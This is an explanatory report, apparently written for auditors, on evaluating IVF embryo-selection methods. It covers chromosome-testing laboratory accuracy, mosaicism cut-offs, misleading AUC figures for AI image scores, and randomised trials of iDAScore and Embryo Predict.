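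Software then sorts the values into categories using cut-offs that vary between laboratories. The clinic that washes its pipettes records an embryo as mosaic at 30 per cent abnormal cells or more, while the studies of mosaic embryos that Bacal and colleagues reviewed typically used a range of 20 to 80 per cent. A reading of 25 per cent would be normal under the first rule and mosaic under the second. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine warns in *Clinical management of mosaic results from preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* that one laboratory may call a biopsy high-level mosaic when another would call it normal or abnormal. The auditor should ask for the underlying values and the cut-offs as well as the category.

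A polygenic score needs far more data than a chromosome count, but a routine chromosome test reads well under 1 per cent of the positions in the genome. *ImputePGTA*, Herasight's account of its own method, describes how to fill in the rest. The company sequences both parents fully, uses the embryo's scattered fragments to work out which stretches of each parent's chromosomes it inherited, and copies the missing variants from the parents. If the software misjudges where one inherited stretch ends and the next begins, or wrongly separates a parent's two copies of a chromosome, it fills in a long run of wrong variants. It also can't find a mutation that neither parent carries. In the output, a guessed variant looks the same as a measured one unless the laboratory reports its uncertainty.

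### Samples with known answers

The auditor can begin with cultured cell lines whose karyotype (full set of chromosomes) is known. A technician places about five cells in a tube and sends it to the laboratory as if it were a patient's biopsy. Mixing normal and abnormal cells in known proportions tests the mosaic calls. An empty tube, for which the laboratory should report no result, tests for contamination. Correct results show that the chemistry, sequencer and software can count chromosomes in a small, clean sample, but they don't show how well the laboratory handles cells damaged by the biopsy laser. Ottolini, Caroselli and Capalbo (2026), in *Reproductive outcomes of mosaic embryo transfers*, say that laboratories extended the results of cell-mixing experiments to embryos without robust validation on real trophectoderm cells.

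For single-gene tests and polygenic scores, the auditor needs reference genomes, which is DNA from people whose genomes researchers have already read thoroughly. Herasight used public data on a four-generation family, the Platinum Pedigree. Comparing the laboratory's results with the reference gives its sensitivity (the share of real variants that it finds) and precision (the share of reported variants that are real). If both are high, the laboratory can read variants in DNA of that quality. However, a developer may have tuned its software to the published answers, so a family whose data nobody has published makes a stronger test.

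Blinded duplicates test whether results repeat. The auditor sends the same sample twice under different names, and the test covers only the steps after the duplicate is made. Resubmitting a data file tests only the software. Splitting the DNA after it has been copied also tests the sequencing, but not the biopsy or the copying. Matching results can still be wrong, because a laboratory with a badly placed cut-off will make the same mistake both times. Sending the duplicate to a second laboratory may expose the mistake, unless both laboratories use the same kit and software.

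In an external proficiency scheme, an organiser extends this comparison to many laboratories by sending them all the same samples and scoring their answers. The auditor should ask for the laboratory's results from every round, including failures, even if it is licensed. The auditor should also check whether the samples were purified DNA, which bypasses the steps where a real biopsy is most likely to go wrong.

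Laboratories' results differ enough to justify checking the genetic data first. *Implicit bias in diagnosing mosaicism amongst preimplantation genetic testing providers* (2023) analysed 36,395 biopsies from eight laboratories and found that those reporting little mosaicism called significantly more embryos normal. Bacal and colleagues describe a comparison of four large testing companies in which the one with the highest share of normal calls also had the highest live-birth rate. If that company were missing abnormalities, its birth rate should have been lower, so the other three may have been rejecting good embryos. Bacal and colleagues point out that the clinics with the best embryologists may have sent that company their samples, which could also explain the result.

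### What a second biopsy can settle

A second biopsy taken to check a disputed result samples different cells, so the two results can differ even if the laboratory read both correctly. *Mosaic human preimplantation embryos and their developmental potential* (Capalbo et al., 2021) reports on 365 biopsies from 73 embryos, four from each trophectoderm and one from each inner cell mass. When fewer than half the cells in a trophectoderm biopsy appeared abnormal, only 1 per cent of the abnormalities were found elsewhere in the embryo. The auditor should therefore expect a normal second result after a low-level mosaic call, whether the first reading reflected a small patch of abnormal cells or noise.

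Agreement between biopsies is more informative for abnormalities that affect every cell. *Assessing the Viability of Segmental Aneuploid Embryos* compared the original biopsy with the inner cell mass in 175 donated blastocysts. The two agreed in 94 per cent of embryos with a whole chromosome missing or extra, but in only 25 per cent of those with part of a chromosome missing or duplicated. In 19 per cent of this second group, the inner cell mass was normal. Selection software that receives only the word "abnormal" can't tell these groups apart, so the auditor should check whether the file separates them and whether the software discards both.

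Bacal and colleagues pooled 40 studies that checked biopsies against the inner cell mass or the whole embryo. Further testing confirmed 89.2 per cent of abnormal calls and 94.2 per cent of normal ones. It confirmed only 52.8 per cent of mosaic calls, even when a fully abnormal embryo counted as confirmation. The figure for abnormal calls is probably too high, because most of the donated embryos were abnormal or of poor quality, which left few normal embryos that the test could wrongly call abnormal. Results also varied so much that the confirmation rate for abnormal calls in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 100 per cent.

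Bacal and colleagues recommend against using a second biopsy to settle a patient's abnormal or mosaic result. An auditor should use donated embryos for this test.

### Matching embryos to parents and children

If the laboratory has the parents' DNA, the auditor can check each embryo's genetic data against it without another biopsy. At a position where the mother has only version A and the father only version B, the embryo should have one of each. A few failures scattered across the genome suggest allele dropout. If the father's version is the one missing in most of the failures, the sample may be contaminated with the mother's DNA. If a large share of positions fail, the sample probably comes from another family.

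This check can't detect a swap between siblings. If the laboratory exchanged the tubes of the invented patient's embryos C and D, both sets of DNA would still fit the parents. Sex would reveal the swap only if one embryo was male and the other female, as in about half of sibling pairs. Bacal and colleagues describe a study of wrong results in which the researchers used DNA fingerprinting to look for contamination in only one case, where the baby's sex contradicted the test. A new sample from the stored embryo would identify it, but few clinics will take one without a reason.

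Comparing the original biopsy with the genome of the child who was born tests nearly every step at once. A match confirms that the label was right, that the clinic transferred the intended embryo and that the laboratory read its DNA accurately. The comparison doesn't cover discarded embryos, so it can't show whether a false abnormal result led the clinic to discard a normal one.

At a 2025 conference, Orchid, which sells whole-genome embryo sequencing, presented a comparison of ten children's DNA with embryo biopsies. All ten children matched the biopsies of the embryos that the clinics reported transferring. Sensitivity was 96.80 per cent and precision 97.76 per cent. Each child had about 3.89 million variants, so the biopsy sequencing missed roughly 124,000 of them. Most variants are harmless, but a family can't use the average sensitivity to judge whether the laboratory would find the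 one they are worried about.

The preprint *ImputePGTA*, also from Herasight, compares six reconstructed embryo genomes with those of the resulting children. According to the company, only two of the six came from the sparse sequencing that most clinics use, and the other four came from an older method that measures many more positions. For the two sparsely sequenced embryos, the correlation between reconstructed and actual variants was 0.96, and the polygenic scores were off by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.023 for the older method. If the errors for two siblings are independent and follow a bell curve, the gap between their scores would be off by about 0.23 standard deviations on average. Two embryos with close scores could therefore easily be ranked in the wrong order, however well the scores predict disease.

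A National Society of Genetic Counselors (2025) release describes a study whose lead author is chief product officer of Juniper Genomics, a testing company. The researchers took more than 200 samples from 50 donated embryos and found over 99 per cent agreement between samples from the same embryo. The release doesn't specify which DNA positions they counted. Any two people have the same DNA at most positions, so if they counted every position, even a sample from the wrong embryo could match closely. Herasight's 0.96 is a stricter measure because it covers only variants that can differ between siblings. The lead author also says that genome sequencing could raise the chance of a birth from 55 to 85 per cent per embryo, but agreement between samples of donated embryos isn't evidence for that.

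All three sets of figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them, and the two comparisons with children cover 16 children in total. An auditor can use the figures to decide what to measure, but still needs results from the laboratory under audit.

### Hiding the result until after transfer

The checks above show whether the laboratory read an embryo correctly, but not whether the reading predicts a birth. Comparing births from normal and mosaic embryos can mislead, because clinics usually transfer a mosaic embryo only when the patient has no normal ones, and these patients may have a lower chance of pregnancy with any embryo. In one such comparison, which Ottolini and colleagues summarise, 37.0 per cent of mosaic embryos led to an ongoing pregnancy or birth, against 52.3 per cent of normal ones.

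A non-selection study avoids this bias by hiding the test result until after transfer. The laboratory analyses the biopsy as usual, the clinic chooses an embryo on other grounds, and researchers later compare the hidden results with the births. The result therefore can't determine which patients receive which embryos. This makes a non-selection study the strongest design for judging a genetic label, although it covers only embryos that a clinic was willing to transfer.

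Capalbo and colleagues ran a non-selection trial alongside their biopsy study. The live-birth rate was 43.4 per cent for normal embryos, 42.9 per cent for those with 20 to 30 per cent abnormal cells and 42.0 per cent for those with 30 to 50 per cent. The trial left out embryos with more than 50 per cent abnormal cells.

*Preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy mosaicism reporting lacks clinical predictive value* (Gill, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger double-blinded study that included the higher readings. It followed 9,828 single-embryo transfers from 7,564 IVF cycles at US clinics between February 2020 and October 2022. According to Remembryo's summary for patients, *Large study questions the value of reporting mosaic PGT-A results*, the clinics knew which embryos were clearly abnormal and did not transfer them. The laboratory hid whether each remaining embryo had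 a normal or an intermediate copy number, and clinics chose among them using factors such as embryo quality and the day of biopsy. The main outcome was a live birth, defined as delivery after 24 weeks.

| Hidden reading | Transfers | Live-birth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8,421 | 60.0% |
| Intermediate, under 50% abnormal cells | 1,035 | 55.6% |
| Intermediate, 50% or more | 372 | 46.5% |

These counts come from Ottolini and two colleagues, all of whom worked on the study. The study's abstract groups the embryos slightly differently, with 8,328 normal, 864 with an intermediate reading for part of a chromosome and 562 with an intermediate reading for a whole chromosome.

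Embryos with intermediate readings had an overall live-birth rate of 53.2 per cent. After adjustment for other factors, their odds of a live birth were 21 per cent lower than for normal embryos (odds ratio 0.79, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.70 to 0.89). High-level readings accounted for most of the difference, with an odds ratio of 0.61. The difference for low-level readings was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0503), so the study doesn't prove that these embryos do as well as normal ones, though any disadvantage is small. Miscarriage rates were 12 to 13 per cent in all three groups, and birth defects were about equally common after normal and mosaic transfers.

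Gill and colleagues also tested whether the hidden reading would have improved predictions. Adding it to a model based on ordinary clinical and embryo factors raised the AUC only from 0.552 to 0.555. When they repeated the analysis on 5,487 transfers at European clinics between May 2022 and March 2024, the AUC rose from 0.569 to 0.578, according to the preprint, *PGT-A Mosaicism Reporting Lacks Clinical Predictive Value*. Neither increase was statistically significant. But both models were barely better than chance without the reading, and AUC changes little when a factor affects few embryos. The small change is therefore compatible with the 13.5-point gap in births for the 3.8 per cent of embryos with high-level readings.

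These results are a strong argument against discarding embryos because of a mosaic label. Software that removed every embryo with an intermediate reading would have discarded 1,407 embryos in the US study, 749 of which led to live births. An auditor should therefore check how the merging step handles the label "mosaic".

Gill and colleagues go further and conclude that, in their setting, the reading should not guide selection at all. Their conclusion is convincing for low-level readings. But for a patient with one normal embryo and one high-level mosaic, the figures support transferring the normal one first, and she couldn't make that choice if the laboratory withheld the reading.

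Embryos with high-level readings may do worse because many of them aren't mosaic. Ottolini and colleagues cite a study that used parental DNA to trace the origin of the abnormality in 141 embryos labelled mosaic. In 43 of the 78 with high-level readings, the error came from the egg or sperm and so should affect every cell. The same was true of only 3 of the 63 with low-level readings. However, *Risk factors associated with meiotic errors in blastocysts with mosaic results* describes a pregnancy with Down syndrome after the transfer of an embryo with a low-level reading. Most clinics in a survey that Bacal and colleagues cite recommend prenatal testing after a mosaic transfer.

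The study's results may not apply to every laboratory. Juno Genetics analysed all the biopsies and called an embryo abnormal only when two kinds of genetic evidence agreed, so a laboratory that relies on copy number alone may put different embryos in its mosaic group. Many of the researchers work for Juno or for the IVIRMA clinic group, although they declare no conflict of interest. The study also does not test the clearly abnormal calls, because the clinics never transferred those embryos. Bacal and colleagues cite two non-selection studies in which embryos were transferred while their abnormal results were hidden, and put the rate of wrong calls in those studies at about 6 per cent.

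### What a 2 per cent error costs a patient with five embryos

Suppose a laboratory wrongly calls 2 per cent of normal embryos abnormal, and the clinic discards every embryo with an abnormal result. If n of a patient's embryos are truly normal, the chance that she loses at least one of them is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The table shows the effect for a patient with five embryos. It assumes that the laboratory detects every truly abnormal embryo, that the errors are independent, that each normal embryo has a 60 per cent chance of becoming a baby, and that the patient can keep trying until she has a baby or runs out of embryos.

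| Truly normal embryos | Chance of losing at least one | Share of abnormal calls that are wrong | Chance of a baby with no laboratory errors | Chance of a baby with the 2% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 60.0% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 2.9% | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 100% | 99.0% | 98.8% |

If errors in the genetic data rule out 2 per cent of normal embryos, a patient with only one normal embryo has a 2 per cent chance of being left with none to transfer. A patient with five is more likely to lose one, but the loss barely changes her chance of a baby. A clinic that treats many older patients, who tend to have fewer normal embryos, should therefore worry more about the same error rate.

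The laboratory makes the same mistake at the same rate in every row, but the share of its abnormal calls that are wrong, given in the third column, ranges from 0.5 to 100 per cent. The auditor must therefore ask what a quoted error rate is a percentage of.

Errors do more harm when they affect a whole batch than when they affect embryos independently. If a contaminated reagent spoils all of a patient's results, a patient with three normal embryos has a 2 per cent chance of losing all three, and her chance of a baby falls from 93.6 to 91.7 per cent. With independent errors at the same rate, it would fall to 93.0 per cent. The auditor should therefore check whether false abnormal calls cluster by date, member of staff or patient.

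If about 150 independent samples known to be normal produced no false abnormal calls, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such errors is below 2 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for clean tests. Cell lines would easily supply that many samples but would leave out errors from the biopsy. Donated embryos would include those errors, but the auditor could not be certain that every embryo was normal.

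## Testing whether an image score picks the right embryo

Once the auditor has confirmed that the laboratory data are reliable, they can test the predictions. It is easiest to start with image scores, because a transfer gives a result within weeks and clinics keep years of embryo photographs with records of the outcomes. The auditor can run the model on old images and check whether embryos that led to pregnancies scored higher than those that didn't. This is cheap and puts no patient at risk, but the results are easy to misread, and some of the questions that matter most to patients need a randomised trial.

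### Missing outcomes

Nobody learns what a discarded embryo would have become, and the discarded embryos aren't a random sample, because the clinic chose them using its own selection rule. Most of the stored data therefore lack outcomes. In the dataset behind the second version of Vitrolife's iDAScore, clinics had discarded 147,741 of the 181,428 embryos, or 81 per cent (Lassen, Kragh and colleagues, 2023, *Development and validation of deep learning based embryo selection across multiple days*).

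A developer can leave the discarded embryos out of a test or count them as failures. Counting them as failures can raise the AUC a great deal without making the score any better at choosing. AUC is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure that the score puts in the right order. Suppose a clinic has transferred 100 embryos, 50 of which led to a pregnancy, and the score orders 65 per cent of the pairs correctly. The developer then adds 150 discarded embryos as failures. Most of these had stopped growing or looked plainly abnormal, so the score ranks the successes above them in 95 per cent of the new pairs. The AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.875.

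| Successes compared with | Pairs | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 failed transfers | 2,500 | 1,625 | 0.65 |
| 150 discarded embryos | 7,500 | 7,125 | 0.95 |
| Both groups together | 10,000 | 8,750 | 0.875 |

The AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.875 although the model hasn't changed. It gives an embryologist the same help as before in choosing between two usable embryos.

The effect is just as large in real data. For embryos grown for five days or more, Lassen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.954 when discarded embryos count as failures and 0.707 among transferred embryos alone. Their test set held 801 successes, 1,621 failed transfers and 17,185 discarded embryos, so more than nine in ten of the embryos counted as failures had never been transferred. The two AUCs imply that successes outranked discarded embryos about 98 per cent of the time. Lassen and colleagues, who all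 work for Vitrolife, report both AUCs, and an auditor should ask every vendor to do the same.

Kragh and Karstoft (2021), in *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*, argue that software meant to sort embryos without human preselection needs testing on all of them, including the poor ones. Software that advises on embryos an embryologist has already approved needs testing on those. But even for fully automatic software, counting a discarded embryo as a failure assumes that the embryologist was right to discard it. The test would therefore penalize a model for correctly identifying a good embryo among the discards.

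Leaving out the discarded embryos creates a different problem when a developer compares the model with embryologists. Kragh and Karstoft simulated two scoring methods of equal ability, each with an AUC of 0.76 across 1,000 embryos. The first method stood in for the embryologist and chose every embryo that scored above a cut-off for transfer. They then compared the two methods on the chosen embryos only.

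| Correlation between the two methods | AUC of the method that chose the embryos | AUC of the other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

On stored transfers, the embryologists' grading looks worse than a new scoring method because it was already used to choose the embryos. Those they graded poorly were removed, and the rest all have high grades that barely distinguish one from another. The new method's scores can still vary over their full range, so a method that is no better than the embryologists will tend to beat them. Kragh worked for Vitrolife, which sells such a method, but the paper still concludes that only randomised trials can make the comparison fairly.

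Some checks on stored data are simpler. If 30 per cent of transfers succeed, a program that always predicts failure is right 70 per cent of the time, so 70 per cent accuracy may not show that a program can tell embryos apart. Kragh and Karstoft also want developers to put all of a patient's embryos in either the training data or the test data, because siblings resemble each other and tend to share outcomes. Testing on data from a clinic or period not used in training is a still stronger check.

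The auditor also needs enough transfers to estimate the AUC precisely. With 40 successes and 60 failures, a measured AUC of 0.65 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.76, so the score could be nearly useless or better than any figure given here for transferred embryos. With 1,000 transfers at the same success rate, the interval would narrow to about 0.61 to 0.69. A single clinic may need several years to collect that many.

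### Comparing embryos from the same patient

The hypothetical patient wants to know which of her own embryos to use. A pooled AUC mostly compares embryos from different women, so a score can do well by picking up the mother's age, which doesn't help rank embryos from the same woman.

Suppose a clinic carries out 100 transfers in younger women, of which 60 succeed, and 100 in older women, of which 20 succeed. A score of 1 for every younger woman and 0 for every older woman has an AUC of 0.71, counting ties as half, which matches iDAScore's result among transferred embryos.

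This matters for products that take the mother's age as an input. According to the FDA's summary, Alife Health's Embryo Predict first scores the image, then combines that score with the patient's age, whether the egg came from a donor, and the day of culture. Only the image and the day of culture can differ between sibling embryos. The summary also describes a calibration analysis, which compared scores with observed pregnancy rates at US clinics that had no part in training. Pregnancy rates generally rose with the score. Age could explain some of that rise, so an auditor should ask for the same analysis within narrow age bands, or for the image score alone. The FDA says the output, a number from 0 to 1, is not a direct prediction of pregnancy, so a clinic shouldn't tell a patient that a score of 0.6 means a 60 per cent chance.

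Chromosome testing also changes the comparison. One of the 22 clinics in Lassen and colleagues' data routinely tested its embryos and transferred only those with normal results. Among its transfers the AUC was 0.516, close to chance. The same score separated that clinic's normal embryos from its abnormal ones with an AUC of 0.68. The score therefore seems to work partly by detecting chromosomal abnormality, so it has less to detect once testing has removed the abnormal embryos. Dirican describes a series of 1,952 transfers in which another automatic score also lost predictive value after chromosome testing. The invented patient's embryos B and D have both tested normal, so B's higher score (8.1 against 6.2) may mean very little. A clinic that tests most of its embryos should ask for the AUC among transfers of embryos that tested normal.

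Comparing siblings directly, using patients who had several transfers from one egg collection, introduces its own bias because most patients stop when a transfer succeeds. In almost every pair with one failure and one success, the failed embryo was transferred first because the embryologist ranked it higher. The test therefore counts the embryologist as wrong on nearly all pairs. It gives a low score to a model that agrees with the embryologist and a high score to one that reverses the embryologist's order. Patients who return for a second child supply some pairs in which the success came first, but they are also a selected group.

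Transferring two embryos at once would remove the effect of order, but if only one implants, the clinic usually can't tell which. Lassen and colleagues excluded 13,198 embryos because they came from transfers in which only some embryos succeeded. Comparing each baby's DNA with the embryos' biopsy data, where it exists, could recover some of these cases.

Kragh and Karstoft point to one outcome that does cover whole cohorts, the chromosome result. When a laboratory biopsies all of a patient's blastocysts, every embryo gets this result whatever its rank, so an auditor can check whether the normal ones score highest. This tests whether the score can predict a chromosome result, which the patient may be about to get from the biopsy anyway, but not whether it can predict which normal embryo will implant.

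### A quiz with 1,681 pairs

Wygocki, Gilewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection*, gave the same test to 20 embryologists and a model called EMBRYOAID. Each question showed photographs of two day-5 blastocysts from the same clinic. Each embryo had been transferred alone, one successfully and the other not, and the task was to pick the successful one. Success meant a positive pregnancy test in 1,237 pairs and a live birth in the other 444. Six clinics in Europe, Latin America and Asia supplied the images, which dated from 2012 to 2022.

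The model chose correctly in 70.1 per cent of pairs. The embryologists ranged from 64.2 to 68.9 per cent and averaged about 67.7. On the live-birth pairs, the model scored 67.6 per cent and the embryologists between 60.4 and 67.4. The embryologists had between 2 and 37 years of experience, but this made no visible difference to their scores.

To test whether the model's lead was more than luck, Wygocki and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs that either the model or the embryologist got right, but not both. The model was significantly better than 14 of the 20 embryologists. The embryologists' majority vote on each pair scored 69.5 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model's score (p = 0.538). A clinic could therefore get about the same accuracy by asking several embryologists, though software is cheaper.

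The format has several strengths. Everyone saw the same images, nobody had to turn a grade into a yes-or-no verdict, and picking one of two embryos is closer to the job than predicting a pregnancy from a single photograph. The percentage of correct answers also estimates AUC, so it can be compared, at least loosely, with other published figures for transferred embryos.

But the researchers matched the pairs only by clinic, so the two embryos generally came from different patients, who could differ in age, diagnosis and previous treatment. A model that detected signs of a younger mother would score well even if it couldn't rank one woman's embryos. Matching by clinic also doesn't account for changes within a clinic over ten years, such as a new microscope arriving at the same time as better culture methods. The model's ability to choose between sibling embryos remains untested.

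The missing outcomes also favour the model in this quiz. Embryologists had selected every embryo in it for transfer, and the 20 contestants probably judge embryos much as those who made the selection did. In Kragh and Karstoft's simulation, the new method's AUC was 0.02 higher than that of an equally good method even when the two were almost identical, and 0.07 higher when their correlation was 0.75. The model's average lead over the embryologists was 2.4 percentage points, equivalent to 0.024, so selection alone could plausibly have produced all of it.

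Wygocki and colleagues, several of whom work for the model's developer, MIM Fertility, tested the model by cross-validation, in which a model trains on part of the data and is tested on the rest, in rotation. An auditor should ask whether, in each rotation, a patient's embryos were all in the training data or all in the test data. The researchers say their results aren't evidence of clinical superiority. They also say nobody has published a prospective comparison of an AI model with standard clinical decisions, but one had already appeared in August 2024.

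### The iDAScore trial

*Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. Each woman was under 42 and had at least two early blastocysts on day 5. The trial excluded women who were using donor eggs or planning genetic tests on their embryos.

An embryologist first graded the embryos by eye and recorded which one to transfer. A computer then randomly assigned the patient either to receive that embryo or to have iDAScore score the embryos and receive the one with the highest score. Because the embryologist had already chosen, the assignment could not influence the choice. Neither the patient nor her doctor knew which method had selected the embryo until after the transfer. The main outcome was clinical pregnancy, meaning a fetal heartbeat on an ultrasound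 scan.

| Outcome after the first transfer | iDAScore | Standard grading | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical pregnancy | 248 of 533 (46.5%) | 257 of 533 (48.2%) | −1.7 |
| Live birth | 212 of 533 (39.8%) | 232 of 533 (43.5%) | −3.8 |
| Clinical pregnancy, fresh transfers | 154 of 320 (48.1%) | 157 of 353 (44.5%) | +3.6 |
| Clinical pregnancy, freeze-all cycles | 94 of 190 (49.5%) | 100 of 163 (61.3%) | −11.9 |

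This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in clinical pregnancy rates ran from −7.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Because the interval extended below −5, the trial did not establish non-inferiority. It also did not establish that iDAScore was worse, since the interval included zero. The result is compatible with almost 8 fewer pregnancies per 100 women with iDAScore, no difference, or about 4 more.

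Saying that the AI failed overstates the case against it. The trial found no significant difference (p = 0.62), but that doesn't mean the methods are equal, because a small enough trial would find no significant difference between almost any two methods. Vitrolife's *Revealing the potential* (2024), a brochure about the trial, describes the pregnancy and live-birth rates as "similar". The percentages are fairly close, but a clinic would be wrong to read "similar" as "shown to be equivalent".

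The trial was too small for its question. Its interval extended 6 points on either side of the observed difference, which is more than the 5-point margin, so even an exact tie would have failed. The software had to finish about a point ahead to pass. If the two methods are truly equal, the number of women needed in each arm is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / m²

Here p is the pregnancy rate, m is the margin, 1.96 is for the 95 per cent interval and 0.84 is for an 80 per cent chance of success (the trial's power). With p = 0.48 and m = 0.05, n is about 1,570 per arm, nearly three times the 533 in the trial. With 533 per arm, the trial had only about a 37 per cent chance of success if the two methods were equally good.

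The planners arrived at a smaller number because they assumed that iDAScore would do better than the embryologists. ANZCTR's *Evaluation of the role of an artificial intelligence system (iDA)* (2020), the trial's registry entry, assumes a 35.4 per cent pregnancy rate with standard grading and a gain of at least 5 percentage points from the software, which gives 494 women per arm. The entry also calls the system IVY and says earlier work had shown it to be a good predictor. Wygocki and colleagues point out that IVY's published AUC of 0.93 came from data in which about 90 per cent of the embryos had never been transferred and were counted as failures. It is unknown whether that figure influenced the planners' assumption, but it could easily mislead anyone planning a trial.

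Illingworth and colleagues attribute the loss of power to higher pregnancy rates than expected, but that explains only a little of it. At the expected rate of 35.4 per cent, the interval would still have extended 5.7 points either way, and the trial would have failed even if the observed pregnancy rates in the two groups had been equal. The researchers also estimate that a future trial would need around 7,800 women to have a 90 per cent chance of success if the true difference is −1.7 points. That estimate seems to rest on a looser statistical test than the one they used. With the same 95 per cent interval, the trial would need about 9,600 women.

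A new trial might need far fewer women if it ran both methods first and randomised only the women for whom they chose different embryos. In the software arm, iDAScore and the embryologist chose the same embryo for 344 of 523 women, or 65.8 per cent. The choice of method made no difference to those women, so including them diluted the comparison. If the overall difference of 1.7 points is real, it amounts to about 5 points among women for whom the methods disagreed. By the same reasoning, the 5-point margin would allow nearly 15 fewer pregnancies with the software per 100 such women, which seems generous. At the same rate of disagreement, the new trial would need to assess about 1,070 women, roughly the number Illingworth and colleagues recruited, and randomise about 370 of them to answer the original question with 80 per cent power.

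The live-birth result is even less favorable to the software, with a difference of −3.8 percentage points and an interval from −9.9 to 2.2. (The paper gives the difference as −3.9, but its counts give −3.8.) Of the clinical pregnancies, 36 of 248 in the software arm did not lead to a recorded live birth, compared with 25 of 257 in the other arm. Chance could explain this gap, but it deserves attention in later trials because developers trained iDAScore to predict a heartbeat rather than a live birth, which is the outcome patients want.

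The results for fresh and frozen embryos are harder to interpret. The software did slightly better than standard grading when clinics transferred an embryo fresh, and much worse in freeze-all cycles, where the clinic freezes every embryo and transfers one later. A test for a difference in effect between the two groups gave p = 0.022. Illingworth and colleagues suggest that the freeze-all patients may have had more embryos to choose from, or that iDAScore may favour embryos that survive freezing less well. They also say the result may be due to chance, and the 61.3 per cent pregnancy rate with standard grading looks unusually high. The paper calls the analysis prespecified in one place and post hoc in another, so an auditor should check the statistical plan. A clinic that freezes all its embryos has reason to want its own evidence before relying on the score.

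Standard grading may also have been better in the trial than in ordinary clinics, because every site followed the same written scheme for ranking embryos. A clinic that grades less consistently might gain more from the software, or might gain as much by adopting the scheme. The software's clear benefit was speed. In a substudy of 38 patients, choosing an embryo took an average of 21 seconds with iDAScore and 208 seconds by eye.

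Vitrolife makes the score and the incubators, and it funded and sponsored the trial. Its employees helped design the trial and write the paper, while independent organisations collected and analysed the data. The disappointing result is some reassurance that the funding did not decide the outcome. The paper says the trial started in January 2020, before its registration in February, but the registry dates the first enrolment to August 2020, a discrepancy that needs explaining. The trial tested iDAScore 1.2. Lassen and colleagues have since described version 2.0, which had a slightly higher AUC than version 1 on stored transfers (0.694 compared with 0.672), but the trial result may not apply to version 2.0.

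### Alife's trial and other randomised evidence

The FDA's summary for Embryo Predict describes a randomised trial called LOTUS at seven US sites. The trial enrolled 444 patients according to the summary and 440 according to Alife Health (2026). The main outcome was again clinical pregnancy, defined here as a heartbeat on a scan at six to eight weeks. The main safety outcome was the number of adverse events related to the device. LOTUS also recorded how often the software's choice of the best embryo differed from the embryologist's.

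LOTUS tested a different claim from the one tested in the iDAScore trial. In one arm, embryologists used only their site's usual grading. In the other, they graded the embryos and then used the score to choose, but they or the doctor could override it. The result therefore applies to embryologists working with the software, and it depends on how often they followed the score. It can't show how well selection by the score alone would work. The randomisation balanced the arms by age, site and whether patients had chromosome testing, so it should be possible to report tested embryos separately, although each group would be small.

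Alife Health's announcement says that the LOTUS trial supported the clearance, but it gives no pregnancy rates. An auditor needs the number of pregnancies in each arm and the confidence interval for the difference. LOTUS enrolled 444 patients, which limits how precisely it can measure that difference. If the analysis included all of them and about half became pregnant, the interval would extend about 9 percentage points on either side of the measured difference. Equal pregnancy rates in the two arms would therefore be consistent with the software causing up to about 9 fewer or 9 more pregnancies per 100 patients.

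The auditor should also ask about any interim analyses. *Evaluation of the Effect on Ongoing Pregnancy Rate of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Barash, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presented an interim analysis of a randomised trial that appears to be LOTUS. Its co-author Vaishali Suraj is the contact in the LOTUS registry entry, which Veeva's *Evaluation of the Alife Hera System as an Adjunctive Tool* reproduces. The abstract's title refers to ongoing pregnancy, whereas the registered aim concerns a heartbeat at six to eight weeks. Interim analyses are normal, but if anyone could have stopped or changed the trial because of the results, the final analysis has to allow for it.

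There is little other randomised evidence. Illingworth and colleagues cite two earlier trials of simpler algorithms, neither of which found a difference in ongoing pregnancies. One algorithm ranked embryos on day 3, and the other needed an embryologist to mark the timing of cell divisions. Dirican cites a Cochrane review of nine trials with 2,955 participants, which found no evidence that time-lapse incubators themselves change pregnancy or birth rates.

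Sources disagree about whether there are other randomised trials. Dirican, writing in June 2026, calls the iDAScore trial the only published randomised trial of deep-learning selection. Scientific American mentions a small randomised trial from 2025 in which AI did at least as well as traditional methods. A small trial would have a wide confidence interval, so it could not settle whether AI selects embryos as well as traditional methods do. Auditors should search the trial registries again at each audit and check the status of the registered NICS-AI trial.

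### Why a better order may not mean more babies

Suppose a score really does rank embryos better than an embryologist. A patient who eventually uses all her embryos may still be no more likely to have a baby. If her embryos have chances p₁, p₂ and so on of becoming a baby, and one transfer doesn't affect the next, her chance of at least one baby is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Changing the order of the embryos changes only the order of the multiplication, not the result. Dirican concludes that re-ordering cannot in principle change cumulative live births, the total from all transfers that follow one egg collection.

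The table shows results for a patient with two usable embryos, one with a 60 per cent chance of leading to a baby and the other with a 30 per cent chance. She stops having transfers once she has a baby. The last column shows the results if 30 per cent of patients give up after a failed first transfer.

| Strategy | Baby from the first transfer | Baby if she persists | Average transfers if she persists | Baby if 30% of patients give up |
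|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better embryo first | 60% | 72% | 1.4 | 68.4% |
| Weaker embryo first | 30% | 72% | 1.7 | 59.4% |
| Weaker embryo discarded | 60% | 60% | 1.0 | 60% |

Good ranking saves this patient time, money and perhaps a miscarriage. Dirican suggests judging scores by time to pregnancy, miscarriages per transfer and the number of transfers per live birth. Ranking can also raise the number of babies if some patients give up early, as the last column shows. The size of that benefit depends on how many patients give up, which varies with the cost of treatment and the support they get. A vendor that claims more births from better ranking should say how many patients it assumes will give up early.

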